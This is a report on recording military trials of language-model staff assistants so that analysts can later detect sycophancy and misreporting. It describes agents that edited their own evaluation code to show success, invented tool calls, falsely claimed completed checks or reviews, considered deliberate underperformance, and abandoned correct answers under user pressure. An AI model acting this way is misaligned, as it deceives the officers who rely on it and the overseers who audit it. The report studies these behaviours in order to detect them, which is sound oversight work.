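# Recording military field trials so that a language model's dispositions can be analysed afterwards

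## What is a model disposition, and why look for one in the record of a field trial?

Military staffs have begun using assistants built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for planning, reporting and intelligence work. A service may put such an assistant through a field trial, which is an exercise, experiment or operational test in which real users do realistic work with the system. Evaluators usually use a trial to judge performance, such as whether the plans were sound and how much time the staff saved. A trial can also provide evidence about the model's dispositions (some researchers say "propensities"), meaning what it tends to do across situations rather than what it is able to do. Examples include whether it shifts its answers towards what a commander seems to want and whether it describes its own work truthfully. Analysts can study such questions months later,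 but only if somebody stored an interaction log, the time-ordered record of everything that passed between the model, its tools and its operators.

Little published work deals with this practice in military trials. Most of the relevant evidence comes from civilian studies of AI system logs, from test policy, and from incident investigations.

### How a staff assistant works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It handles both as tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. By itself, it cannot look anything up or remember anything from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, builds its inputs, gives it tools and runs it step by step.

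Suppose a logistics officer types "Which depots can refuel 2nd Battalion tomorrow?" The scaffold combines that message with a set of standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, any documents found by a search and the results of earlier tool use. Together these form the assembled input, the complete text and data that the model receives at one step. For this seven-word question, the assembled input may be fifteen thousand words long, most of which the officer never saw.

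The model may then write an answer or a tool call, which is a request for another program to act, such as a query to a fuel database. The scaffold passes the request on, adds the result or error message to the input, and runs the model again. This can happen a few times or thousands of times before the model gives an answer. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that precedes the answer and that the model's provider may show in full, in summary or not at all. Finally, the officer reads the answer and makes the operator decision, which is whether to accept, edit, check, reject or ignore it. If the assistant only drafts and looks things up, its text starts to affect the exercise at this point.

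In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop for civilian systems that plan and act with little human input, which they call agents. They warn that it can be hard to work out afterwards what input an agent received, because the test's designers, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of it.

### Dispositions and capabilities

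A model that can read a map overlay and work out that a bridge is down has a capability. Whether it mentions this to a colonel who has just said he likes the route over that bridge depends on its disposition, which a test of map reading would not show.

A model's disposition is its tendency to behave in a certain way in a given type of situation. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a single reply is weak evidence of a disposition. Analysts want to know how often the behaviour occurs across many situations of that type, and what makes it more or less frequent.

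Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, whatever the evidence. For example, two intelligence officers might give an assistant the same dozen reports. One writes that he expects the main attack in the north, the other that he expects it in the south, and the assistant tells each that the reports support his view. At least one officer is wrong, and the assistant has endorsed his assessment. Neither has reason to suspect this, since each sees only his own conversation. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because a model is right to agree with the officer who expects a northern attack if the reports support him.

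A model misreports when it gives a false or misleading account of what it did, found or failed to do. For example, an officer asks an assistant to check the ammunition at four supply points. Three database queries succeed and one times out, but the assistant writes that it has checked all four. This is misreporting whether or not the model intended to mislead the officer. The error message may not have influenced the answer because it was deep in a long input, or training may have favoured reports that sound complete.

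### Why a performance score can miss both

Suppose an assistant does the same planning task twice. Each time, it must propose a refuelling plan based on the stocks at three depots. Exercise control, the staff who run the scenario and know its true state, will mark each plan against the ground truth, here the actual stock levels.

In Run A, all three queries return current figures, and the assistant writes a plan. In Run B, the query for the third depot fails. The assistant uses a figure from yesterday's situation report, which happens to still be correct, and writes that it has confirmed current stocks at all three depots. The two plans are correct and match word for word, and exercise control gives both full marks.

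But the plan in Run B was correct by luck, and the sentence about confirmed stocks was false. If the third depot had issued its fuel overnight, the same conduct would have sent a battalion to an empty depot with a written assurance that somebody had checked the stocks.

Civilian logs contain real conduct of a similar kind. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents altered the code of their own evaluation so that it reported success however they had performed. In other cases, an agent asked to reproduce a figure read it from an existing file and never ran the analysis. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test in its reasoning, then answered honestly. A grader who saw only that answer would have found nothing wrong. These cases come mostly from tests of software and research tasks, which are very different from staff work, and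 they don't show how common the conduct is. They do show that it occurs and that final results can fail to reveal it.

The nearest evidence on sycophancy in their paper comes from a customer-service test, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline passengers under a written company policy. The researchers picked 13 tasks in which the simulated passenger had instructions to press for an exception. They then had a language model label every case in the logs where the agent gave way and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the test's standard measure, an estimate of how often a model completes a task correctly five times out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way.

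The comparison covers only thirteen tasks, and both models are old. Giving in to a passenger who insists on a favour is also not quite the same as adopting a colonel's reading of the enemy when the colonel has asked for an assessment. Still, the comparison shows that models with equal scores can respond very differently to pressure from a user.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict how a system will behave in practice, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in circumstances. They are answering the civilian form of an objection a commander might raise, that only results count, however the assistant arrived at them. Their answer seems right for field trials too. The score is enough to judge a single refuelling plan, but a trial is held to learn how the assistant will behave in later use.

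### Where the US military runs such models

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, offers commercial language models to its personnel through a portal called GenAI.mil. It announced the portal in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The department expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

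The GenAI.mil portal had 1.3 million users and received tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to a War Department release of May 2026. By September it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The May release also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers information up to secret and Level 7 covers highly restricted data. The terms on which commercial AI enters these networks are still changing. In late October the department's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study of them that may take a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI,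 Cloud on Classified Networks*.

The best-known platform on the classified side is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists generative AI among its functions. All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command has been able to get accounts since 1 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the November renaming of the Pentagon office responsible for the system, which had long been the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

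It is unclear from public accounts how much of this use involves tools and how much is plain chat. The War Department's release reported hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. But an unnamed official interviewed in September for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained that they couldn't build agents there at all.

Some of the staff uses that officials have described resemble the refuelling example. US Transportation Command built a tool on Maven that summarises the previous 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of staff time. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays this claim from a single interview with an official. A Pentagon task force built an agent for spot reports, which are short reports on events as they happen. The task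 force's leader says the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Both figures measure time, so they don't show whether a summary would mention that a data feed had failed.

### An invented trial, and why the analysis comes afterwards

From here on, this report uses a fictional trial as its example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In a ten-day headquarters exercise, 200 operators each have 40 exchanges a day with a staff assistant, for a total of 80,000 exchanges. An exchange is one message from the operator and everything that follows, up to the operator's decision. The average assembled input is 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. If each exchange had only one assembled input, the model would take in 1.6 billion tokens over the ten days. The true total would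 be higher, because every tool call leads to a further step with its own input.

Suppose the assistant misreports its work in one exchange in a thousand. The trial would contain about 80 false reports, or eight a day across the whole headquarters. At least 120 of the 200 operators would never receive one. Those who did would probably not recognise it, since a report of a completed check looks the same whether or not the check took place. Interviews at the end of the exercise would therefore reveal very little. To see the pattern, someone would have to compare what the model wrote with what its tools returned across all the exchanges.

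In practice, most of that work has to happen after the trial, partly because nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and a headquarters full of people adds more surprises. Somebody may notice on the eighth day that the assistant seems to agree more readily with colonels than with captains. With a log, an analyst can check for the same pattern in the first seven days without relying on people's memories.

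The staff also cannot easily repeat the trial to answer the new question. Ten days with 200 operators takes 2,000 working days of military time, not counting the exercise staff. The operators would come back knowing the scenario and how the assistant tends to respond, so they would type different things.

The model may also no longer be available. Early in 2026 Anthropic's models ran on Maven, but the department moved to other suppliers after a dispute over what limits the company could set on military use. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that by the autumn a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. A unit that had tested Claude, Anthropic's model, on Maven in January could not have repeated the trial there in November, but it could still have read the logs. The findings would apply to Claude and not to the model that replaced it.

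Kirgis and colleagues also argue that closely reading a small set of logs yields more information than spending the same money on further runs. They have automated tests in mind, where a further run takes computer time. The advantage ought to be larger when a further run means calling up 200 staff officers, though having a model read 1.6 billion tokens also costs money.

This analysis depends on which records the trial kept. If exercise control had filed only the finished refuelling plans, a later analyst could not tell Run A from Run B, because the two plans are identical and the failed query appears only in the result that the database returned.

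## How can a record show that a model told its user what he wanted to hear?

An analyst could find the failed query in Run B by its error message in the log. Sycophancy is harder to find because no single entry shows it.

Suppose that on the third day of the invented trial a major writes, "I think the northern bridge will take our tanks. Which route should we use?" The assistant recommends the northern route and says the bridge will carry the tanks. The assistant may be right. Even if it is wrong, it might have made the same mistake for a captain who gave no opinion, perhaps because the only engineer report in its input was out of date. To call the answer sycophantic, an analyst needs some idea of what the assistant would have written if the major had not given his opinion.

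### The counterfactual definition

Sycophancy about a factual claim is the probability that the model endorses the claim when the user has voiced it, minus the probability that it does so when he has not, with all else equal:

sycophancy = P(endorses, given voiced) − P(endorses, given not voiced)

Here, endorsing a claim means stating it as true. If the assistant would endorse the claim about the bridge in 70 of 100 attempts after hearing the major's opinion and in 20 of 100 without it, the difference is 50 percentage points. If it would endorse the claim 70 times either way, the difference is zero, and the assistant is often wrong about the bridge but isn't being sycophantic.

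Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue in *SWAY* for treating sycophancy as a causal claim of this kind: the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. Their measure compares two opposite opinions instead of comparing an opinion with none. They divide the rate at which a model gives an answer when the user suggests it by the rate when the user suggests the opposite, and take the base-10 logarithm. On moral disputes from an internet forum, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it gave a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user suggested it as when he suggested the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3.

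This ratio needs no ground truth, so it would suit questions for which exercise control has no answer key, such as which of two workable plans is better. But it leaves out how the model answers when nobody expresses a view, which is the natural baseline for a question with a known answer.

In any one exchange, the major either gave his opinion or didn't, so the log contains at most one side of the comparison. Analysts can look for similar exchanges to stand in for the missing side, or try to produce it by replaying the recorded input through the model with the opinion removed.

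### What the definition requires of the record

The log must contain the operator's view in his own words. Bhalla and Gligorić found that models shifted further when the user sounded more certain, and shifted most when he also used the imperative. Officers often write that way. A summary such as "user favoured the northern route" would lose the difference between "maybe north?" and "It's north."

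A user's opinion can influence only the answers that come after he states it. If the major writes "good, that's what I thought" after reading the recommendation, that remark cannot have influenced it. But an opinion he typed on the first day may still be in the conversation history on the third. Only the full input assembled for the model shows whether the model received it.

Likewise, the model receives a user's rank only if the scaffold supplies it, for example through account details or a signature block, even though everybody in the headquarters knows who the colonel is. If the assistant agrees more with colonels than with captains and its inputs never included rank, something else must cause the difference, perhaps how colonels phrase things or which questions they ask.

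An analyst can compare the model's answers before and after the user objects within a single conversation. For example, the model might tell a major at 0900 that a bridge has a 30-tonne limit, then agree at 0910, after he objects, that tanks can cross. The first answer shows roughly what the model would have written at 0910 without the objection. The analyst still has to check that no new engineer report entered the model's input during those ten minutes.

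Finally, an analyst needs to know whether the major was right. Exercise control can supply that, but judging the model's conduct also requires knowing what evidence the model had. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. If the major attached a forged engineer report that exercise control had planted, and the model believed it, the model was deceived, which is a different failing from flattery. An analyst can tell the two apart only if the record includes the attachment.

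### A worked estimate from the invented trial

Suppose analysts check the log against exercise control's answer key and find 300 exchanges in which an operator stated a wrong view about the scenario before the assistant answered. The assistant endorsed 120 of these views, or 40%. For comparison, the analysts take 300 exchanges in which an operator asked a similar question without giving a view. For each, they choose a plausible wrong claim before reading the assistant's reply, so that the reply can't influence their choice. The assistant endorsed 45 of these claims, or 15%.

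The difference is 25 percentage points. If the exchanges are independent, its standard error is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 300) + (0.15 × 0.85 / 300), which is 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 32 points. The assistant would have endorsed about 45 of the operators' 300 wrong views even if the operators hadn't voiced them. The other 75 endorsements are associated with the operators voicing their views, though the count doesn't identify which 75.

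The interval accounts only for random variation. It would be just as narrow if the two sets of exchanges differed in some way unrelated to sycophancy, as they probably would in a field trial. Officers may well offer opinions mostly on hard questions, where reports conflict and the assistant makes more mistakes whoever is asking. The table shows how much this could affect the comparison.

| | Wrong claims that operators voiced | Wrong claims that nobody voiced |
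|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 116 of 240 endorsed (48%) | 29 of 60 endorsed (48%) |
| Easy questions | 4 of 60 endorsed (7%) | 16 of 240 endorsed (7%) |
| All questions | 120 of 300 endorsed (40%) | 45 of 300 endorsed (15%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the operator's opinion makes no difference within either the hard questions or the easy ones. The whole 25-point gap comes from the mix of questions. Analysts therefore have to compare questions of similar difficulty, which requires grading each question's difficulty independently of how the assistant answered it.

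Having several exchanges from the same operator is a lesser problem, since it mostly makes the estimate less certain. Suppose the 300 wrong views came from 60 people with five each, and exchanges from the same person had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. If the comparison set had the same structure, the interval would widen to about 16 to 34 points. If most of the wrong views came from a few stubborn officers, the interval would widen much further, and the result might describe only how the assistant treats those officers.

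The claims may also be poorly matched. An officer's wrong view usually comes from something in the reports, and the same reports are likely to be in the assistant's input. A wrong claim that an analyst made up may have no such support, so the assistant would reject it more easily. Shapira and colleagues faced a similar problem with exam questions and used the wrong option that a separate model found most plausible. A headquarters exercise offers another solution because 200 people are working on one scenario. If one major was wrong about the northern bridge, several other operators probably asked about it without expressing a view, and analysts can check whether the assistant made the same claim to them.

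### How researchers measure sycophancy

Laboratory studies avoid most of these problems by asking the same question twice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They first measured each assistant's accuracy on factual questions, then asked again with a sentence such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. In another test, they let the assistant answer and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

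Those models are long out of date, but newer ones behave the same way. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, whereas every version trained further as an assistant did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these assistant versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An analyst should therefore not assume that a model was less likely to give in to an officer's objections because its first answer was confident.

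Officers sometimes argue with a model at length, and short tests may understate how often the model gives in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test of 500 five-turn conversations that records when the model first abandons its position. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns, with a language model playing a user who is sure of a false belief and answers each reply with a new argument. By the fifth turn, four commercial models had asserted the false belief on between 25% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of 100 items. By the 25th turn, the range was 65% to 97%. These figures include the 2% to 8% of items on which the model never gave the correct answer in the first place.

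A simulated user who never concedes a point is a harsh test, and few staff officers would send 25 messages about one fact. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, did the scoring. It agreed with a human reader on 88% of a sample of 100 turns, which is decent but leaves room for error. The rise from the fifth turn to the 25th is probably too large for scoring errors to explain.

Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning traces of the models that made them available. In 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which a model gave in, the trace still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave in to a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Without the trace, a reader could easily have concluded that the user had persuaded the model.

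Shapira and colleagues found evidence against a desire for approval as a general explanation for why models agree with users' false claims. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic exam questions with a false claim attached, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. The models may instead treat the user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, a wrong assertion in another cell's situation report could produce the same error.

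A low score in the same study does not necessarily indicate a better staff assistant, because an assistant that ignored everybody would score perfectly on the subtraction used above. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions in these averages were correct. Analysts of a field trial should therefore also count how often the assistant accepted corrections that were right. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench on similar grounds: the benchmark's simulated users never give a valid reason to change position, so the test counts every change as a failure.

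Studies of real conversations are closer to what a trial log would allow, but their results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to label about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The model found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. This matches the laboratory results, but pushback was most common in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy was also well above average, so the topic may account for part of the gap. The labelling instructions also contribute to the gap, because one criterion was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and a conversation without a challenge can't fail that criterion.

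Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways in which studies measure sycophancy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs from people who had fallen into delusions, classed a summary that reflects the user's message back to him as sycophantic, and found such summaries in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. That label may be sensible for conversations with a person who is losing touch with reality, but in a headquarters, where repeating an instruction back is standard practice, it would produce thousands of false alarms.

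### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

User satisfaction can't replace these measurements, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

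The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

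OpenAI thinks that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already given a reason to expect trouble from such ratings when they found that, across 15,000 pairs of responses, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

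A questionnaire at the end of a military exercise has the same weakness as a thumbs-up button, because officers will probably rate the assistant highly if it agreed with them, even if it misled them. A headquarters also lacks OpenAI's many regular users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a subtle change in its manner would quickly produce complaints. Two hundred officers who have never used the assistant before have no earlier version to compare it with.

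OpenAI has since measured sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The live comparison is more relevant to a field trial because it uses questions that people really asked.

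### When deference to a commander is proper

Following a user's lawful decision is different from sycophancy. *Digital Yes‐Men* (Kwik, 2025) treats sycophancy as an emerging risk in military decision-support systems, but uses the term for agreement with a user's view even when the view is incorrect. Suppose a colonel has decided to use the northern bridge and is responsible for the result. He might object, with some reason, to checking the record for sycophancy, because an assistant that reopens every decision is no use to him.

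The US Army makes a similar distinction for human staff. *TC 1-05*, a training circular, expects staff officers to understand that all their work serves the commander, even if he rejects their recommendations. It also expects them to give him an unbiased view of the problem and to make a full effort even when they think he will disagree. The same standard is reasonable for an assistant that does part of their work.

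Analysts can label the actions in an output separately from its factual statements. Suppose the colonel writes, "We're crossing at the northern bridge. Draft the order." The engineer report in the assistant's input gives a limit of 30 tonnes, about half the weight of a modern tank. If the assistant drafts the order and adds a line about the limit, it has carried out his decision without endorsing a false belief. If it drafts the order and writes that the bridge is suitable for tanks, the draft is still obedience, but the sentence about the bridge is false, and only that sentence should count as an endorsement in the estimate. The airline agents that gave way to insistent passengers failed in their actions instead, because they did things their instructions forbade.

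An omission is harder to classify. The assistant may draft the order without mentioning the limit, so it warns nobody even though it endorses nothing false. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by having their judge record whether each reply asserted the false belief and whether the correct position appeared in it at all. Analysts of a trial could do the same. Whether the omission matters depends on what the colonel already knew. If he read the engineer report an hour earlier, the log should include that. But if he heard by telephone that engineers had reinforced the bridge, the log won't include it unless an observer wrote it down.

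Commanders also give planning assumptions, such as "assume the bridge holds". A plan that begins "if the bridge holds" uses the assumption without stating it as fact, and Tang and colleagues did not count such conditional statements as giving in. There is a problem if the assistant leaves the condition out of the final order. An analyst needs the intermediate drafts to find where it was dropped.

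## How can a record show that a model misreported its work?

Misreporting is usually easier to establish than sycophancy, because analysts can compare an assistant's report with what it did, without having to estimate what it would otherwise have written. A single exchange may be enough if the log contains every tool call, its result and the final answer.

### Matching claims to evidence

Analysts first split an output into separate claims. For each claim, they decide what log entry would support it, then look for that entry. The claim "I checked the stock at Depot 3" requires a query about Depot 3 and a returned result. The claim "Depot 3 holds 40,000 litres" requires that figure in the result or in a document the model received. The log may support the claim, contradict it or contain nothing relevant.

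Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this method on agents that review files. They counted a report as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicted it. The analyst therefore doesn't have to judge whether the agent meant to mislead or whether the finished work was any good, both of which are difficult to determine.

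Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, sorts claims by the evidence they need. If the assistant reports a tool's output, the analyst checks the stored result. An inference, such as "the depot seems short of drivers", needs facts in the results to support it. If the assistant cites a document, it must have opened that document, and if it writes that it found nothing, the search must have returned no results. A claim without this evidence is unsupported, though it may still be true.

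In Basu's system the scaffold also signs a receipt for each tool call with a key the model never receives, so the model cannot forge a receipt. This precaution is reasonable given the 2026 incident investigation that Smyth and colleagues cite, in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Analysts should therefore take the record of tool calls from the scaffold or the database's own log, not from text the model wrote.

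Marking the finished product cannot replace this comparison. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted values from technical datasheets without the tools it needed to navigate the document or cross-check its answer. The researchers then set the final value to a correct one, producing 50 runs with a right answer and a defective process. Scoring the final value flagged none of these runs, while checking the tool calls flagged all 50. The researchers knew what kind of failure they had planted, so analysts of a headquarters exercise shouldn't expect to detect every case by checking tool calls. The failure of answer scoring to detect any of the defective runs is more likely to carry over.

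Marking only the product can even favour the less honest assistant. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that the usual tests of tool use give an invented value and a truthful report of failure the same score if both leave the answer wrong, and give the invented value a higher score if it happens to be right. Exercise control might therefore give an assistant that wrote "I couldn't reach the third depot" a lower mark than one that guessed.

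### Kinds of misreport and the evidence each needs

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action never taken | "I've sent the request to brigade" | Every tool call, with its full contents |
| Error left out | A stock summary that doesn't mention a failed query | The tool's original result and the input that the model received |
| Completion overstated | "I've reviewed all 40 reports", after opening 25 | The list of reports requested and the text that reached the model |
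| Source invented | A citation of an engineer report that nobody wrote | The documents retrieved and a copy of the document store as it then stood |
| Confidence too high | "Confirmed", for a figure from one old report | The documents behind the claim, with their dates |

To show that a model misreported its work, a record needs the contents of each action as well as its name. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. A log that recorded only "email sent" would not have shown the discrepancy.

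In another case from the same evaluation, an agent booking flights described a reservation page that it had not captured. It then used details from that description to create two events in a real calendar, and told the user that the booking was complete. In a headquarters, a false "confirmed" could end up in a movement table, and other people could then base their plans on it.

Overstated completion has the most evidence behind it. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or a payment service's code. They counted a file as touched if a tool had given the agent at least one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

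The researchers then had a language model compare the agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 213 it did not mention the untouched files. It disclosed them in only 152. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32%.

These rates are probably higher than an average task would produce. The researchers made the sets of files large because simpler ones did not reliably cause the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But the method would suit a headquarters well. If an officer asks for a summary of 40 situation reports, an analyst can check which ones reached the model.

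Some agents hand part of a job to other agents, and the software may store the helpers' work in separate files. Smyth and colleagues collected those files before measuring what an agent had read. If a trial recorded only the main agent, an analyst could accuse it of skipping reports that a helper had read for it.

To show that a model invented a source, analysts need to know which sources existed when the model cited it. A report missing from the document store in November may have been there during the exercise. Basu's system checks web sources by fetching every cited address again, which caught 78.4% of the invented sources in his tests. On a military network, a copy of the document store saved during the exercise would be more reliable.

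Overconfidence is harder to judge from one exchange, because "probable" and "confirmed" have no exact meaning in a log. Analysts can instead collect every statement the assistant marked as confirmed, count how many rest on a current tool result, and check how many were right against exercise control's ground truth. If the assistant was right about 95% of the figures it called confirmed and 94% of those it called probable, the officers could learn almost nothing about a figure's reliability from the label.

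### One query that timed out

On the fifth day of the invented trial, a captain asks whether 2nd Battalion can move the next day and tells the assistant to check the fuel, ammunition and transport databases. The assistant replies, "I checked all three databases. The battalion has the fuel and ammunition it needs, and 18 trucks are available."

The log contains three queries. The fuel and ammunition queries returned stock figures within seconds. The transport query ended after 30 seconds with a time-out message and no data.

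The statements about fuel and ammunition match the results. The statement that the assistant checked all three databases conflicts with the time-out. The assistant did send three queries, but a captain who reads "checked" will assume that three answers came back. If the assistant had written "I queried all three databases", the sentence would have been literally true but would still have hidden the failure. Smyth and colleagues would call that an omission rather than an explicit overclaim, and they count both as misleading.

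The analyst has to search the assembled input separately for the figure of 18 trucks. If it appears in yesterday's situation report, the assistant used an old source without disclosing it. If it appears nowhere in the input, the assistant made it up. As in Run B, even a correct figure would not make it true that the assistant had checked.

Analysts also have to rule out innocent explanations. The scaffold may have automatically repeated the transport query and received an answer, in which case the assistant's claim was true. Or the time-out message may never have reached the model.

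### Misreporting and honest error

A model cannot disclose a failure that its input doesn't show. A piece of software called a wrapper usually turns a database's response into text for the model. A badly written wrapper may turn a time-out into an empty list, which looks to the model like a successful search with no results. If the model then writes "no trucks are available", it has made an honest error, and the wrapper's programmer is at fault.

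*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of tools for AI agents, uses a method that can find such faults. Reviewers compare the tool's own output with the wrapper's output and the agent's response. If the time-out appears in the tool's output but not in the wrapper's, the wrapper lost it. If a trial stored only the database's log, the assistant would look dishonest, because the log would contain an error that the model never received.

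Before analysts call a false report misreporting, they must show that the input the model received when it wrote the claim contained information contradicting it. An input from an earlier step isn't enough, because the scaffold may have shortened or summarised old material since then to save space. If the model reports sending a request to brigade but never sent one, the contradicting information is the absence of that call from the history it received. If the scaffold had cut the first half of that history, the model may have had no way to tell whether it had sent the request.

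Passing this test does not prove that the model intended to mislead anyone, but misreporting does not require intent.

Tools can also return wrong results without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in tools used by six models. The models responded as though something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool gave an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they recognised the fault. If the transport database silently returns last week's figures and the assistant repeats them, the assistant has accurately reported what it found, even though the figures are wrong.

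Factual errors seem to be more common than misreports, at least for one older model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major factual error in 22.0% of responses from o3 and 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The company's separate check for deception, described below, flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The two checks used different methods, so the difference between their figures is not meaningful. Still, analysts who counted every false statement as a misreport would probably overstate misreporting considerably.

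### What a reasoning trace adds

A reasoning trace can help explain a false report. Suppose the trace before the answer about trucks reads, "Transport query timed out. Yesterday's report has 18, use that." The model restated the timeout message before leaving it out of the reply, so the message was not simply lost in a long input. The SPINE test of sycophancy found the same pattern in models that gave in to the user while their traces still held the correct position.

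A trace can leave out what influenced the answer. Smyth and colleagues cite two studies of this problem, Turpin et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2025). In more recent tests of GPT-5.5 by OpenAI, a second model read the traces and judged what GPT-5.5 had relied on. Some questions were about health and included the patient's own diagnosis. The traces often raised the possibility that this diagnosis was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. The second model reasonably concluded that GPT-5.5 hadn't used it. But taken together, the answers leaned towards the patient's diagnosis, which nobody could have found by reading one trace.

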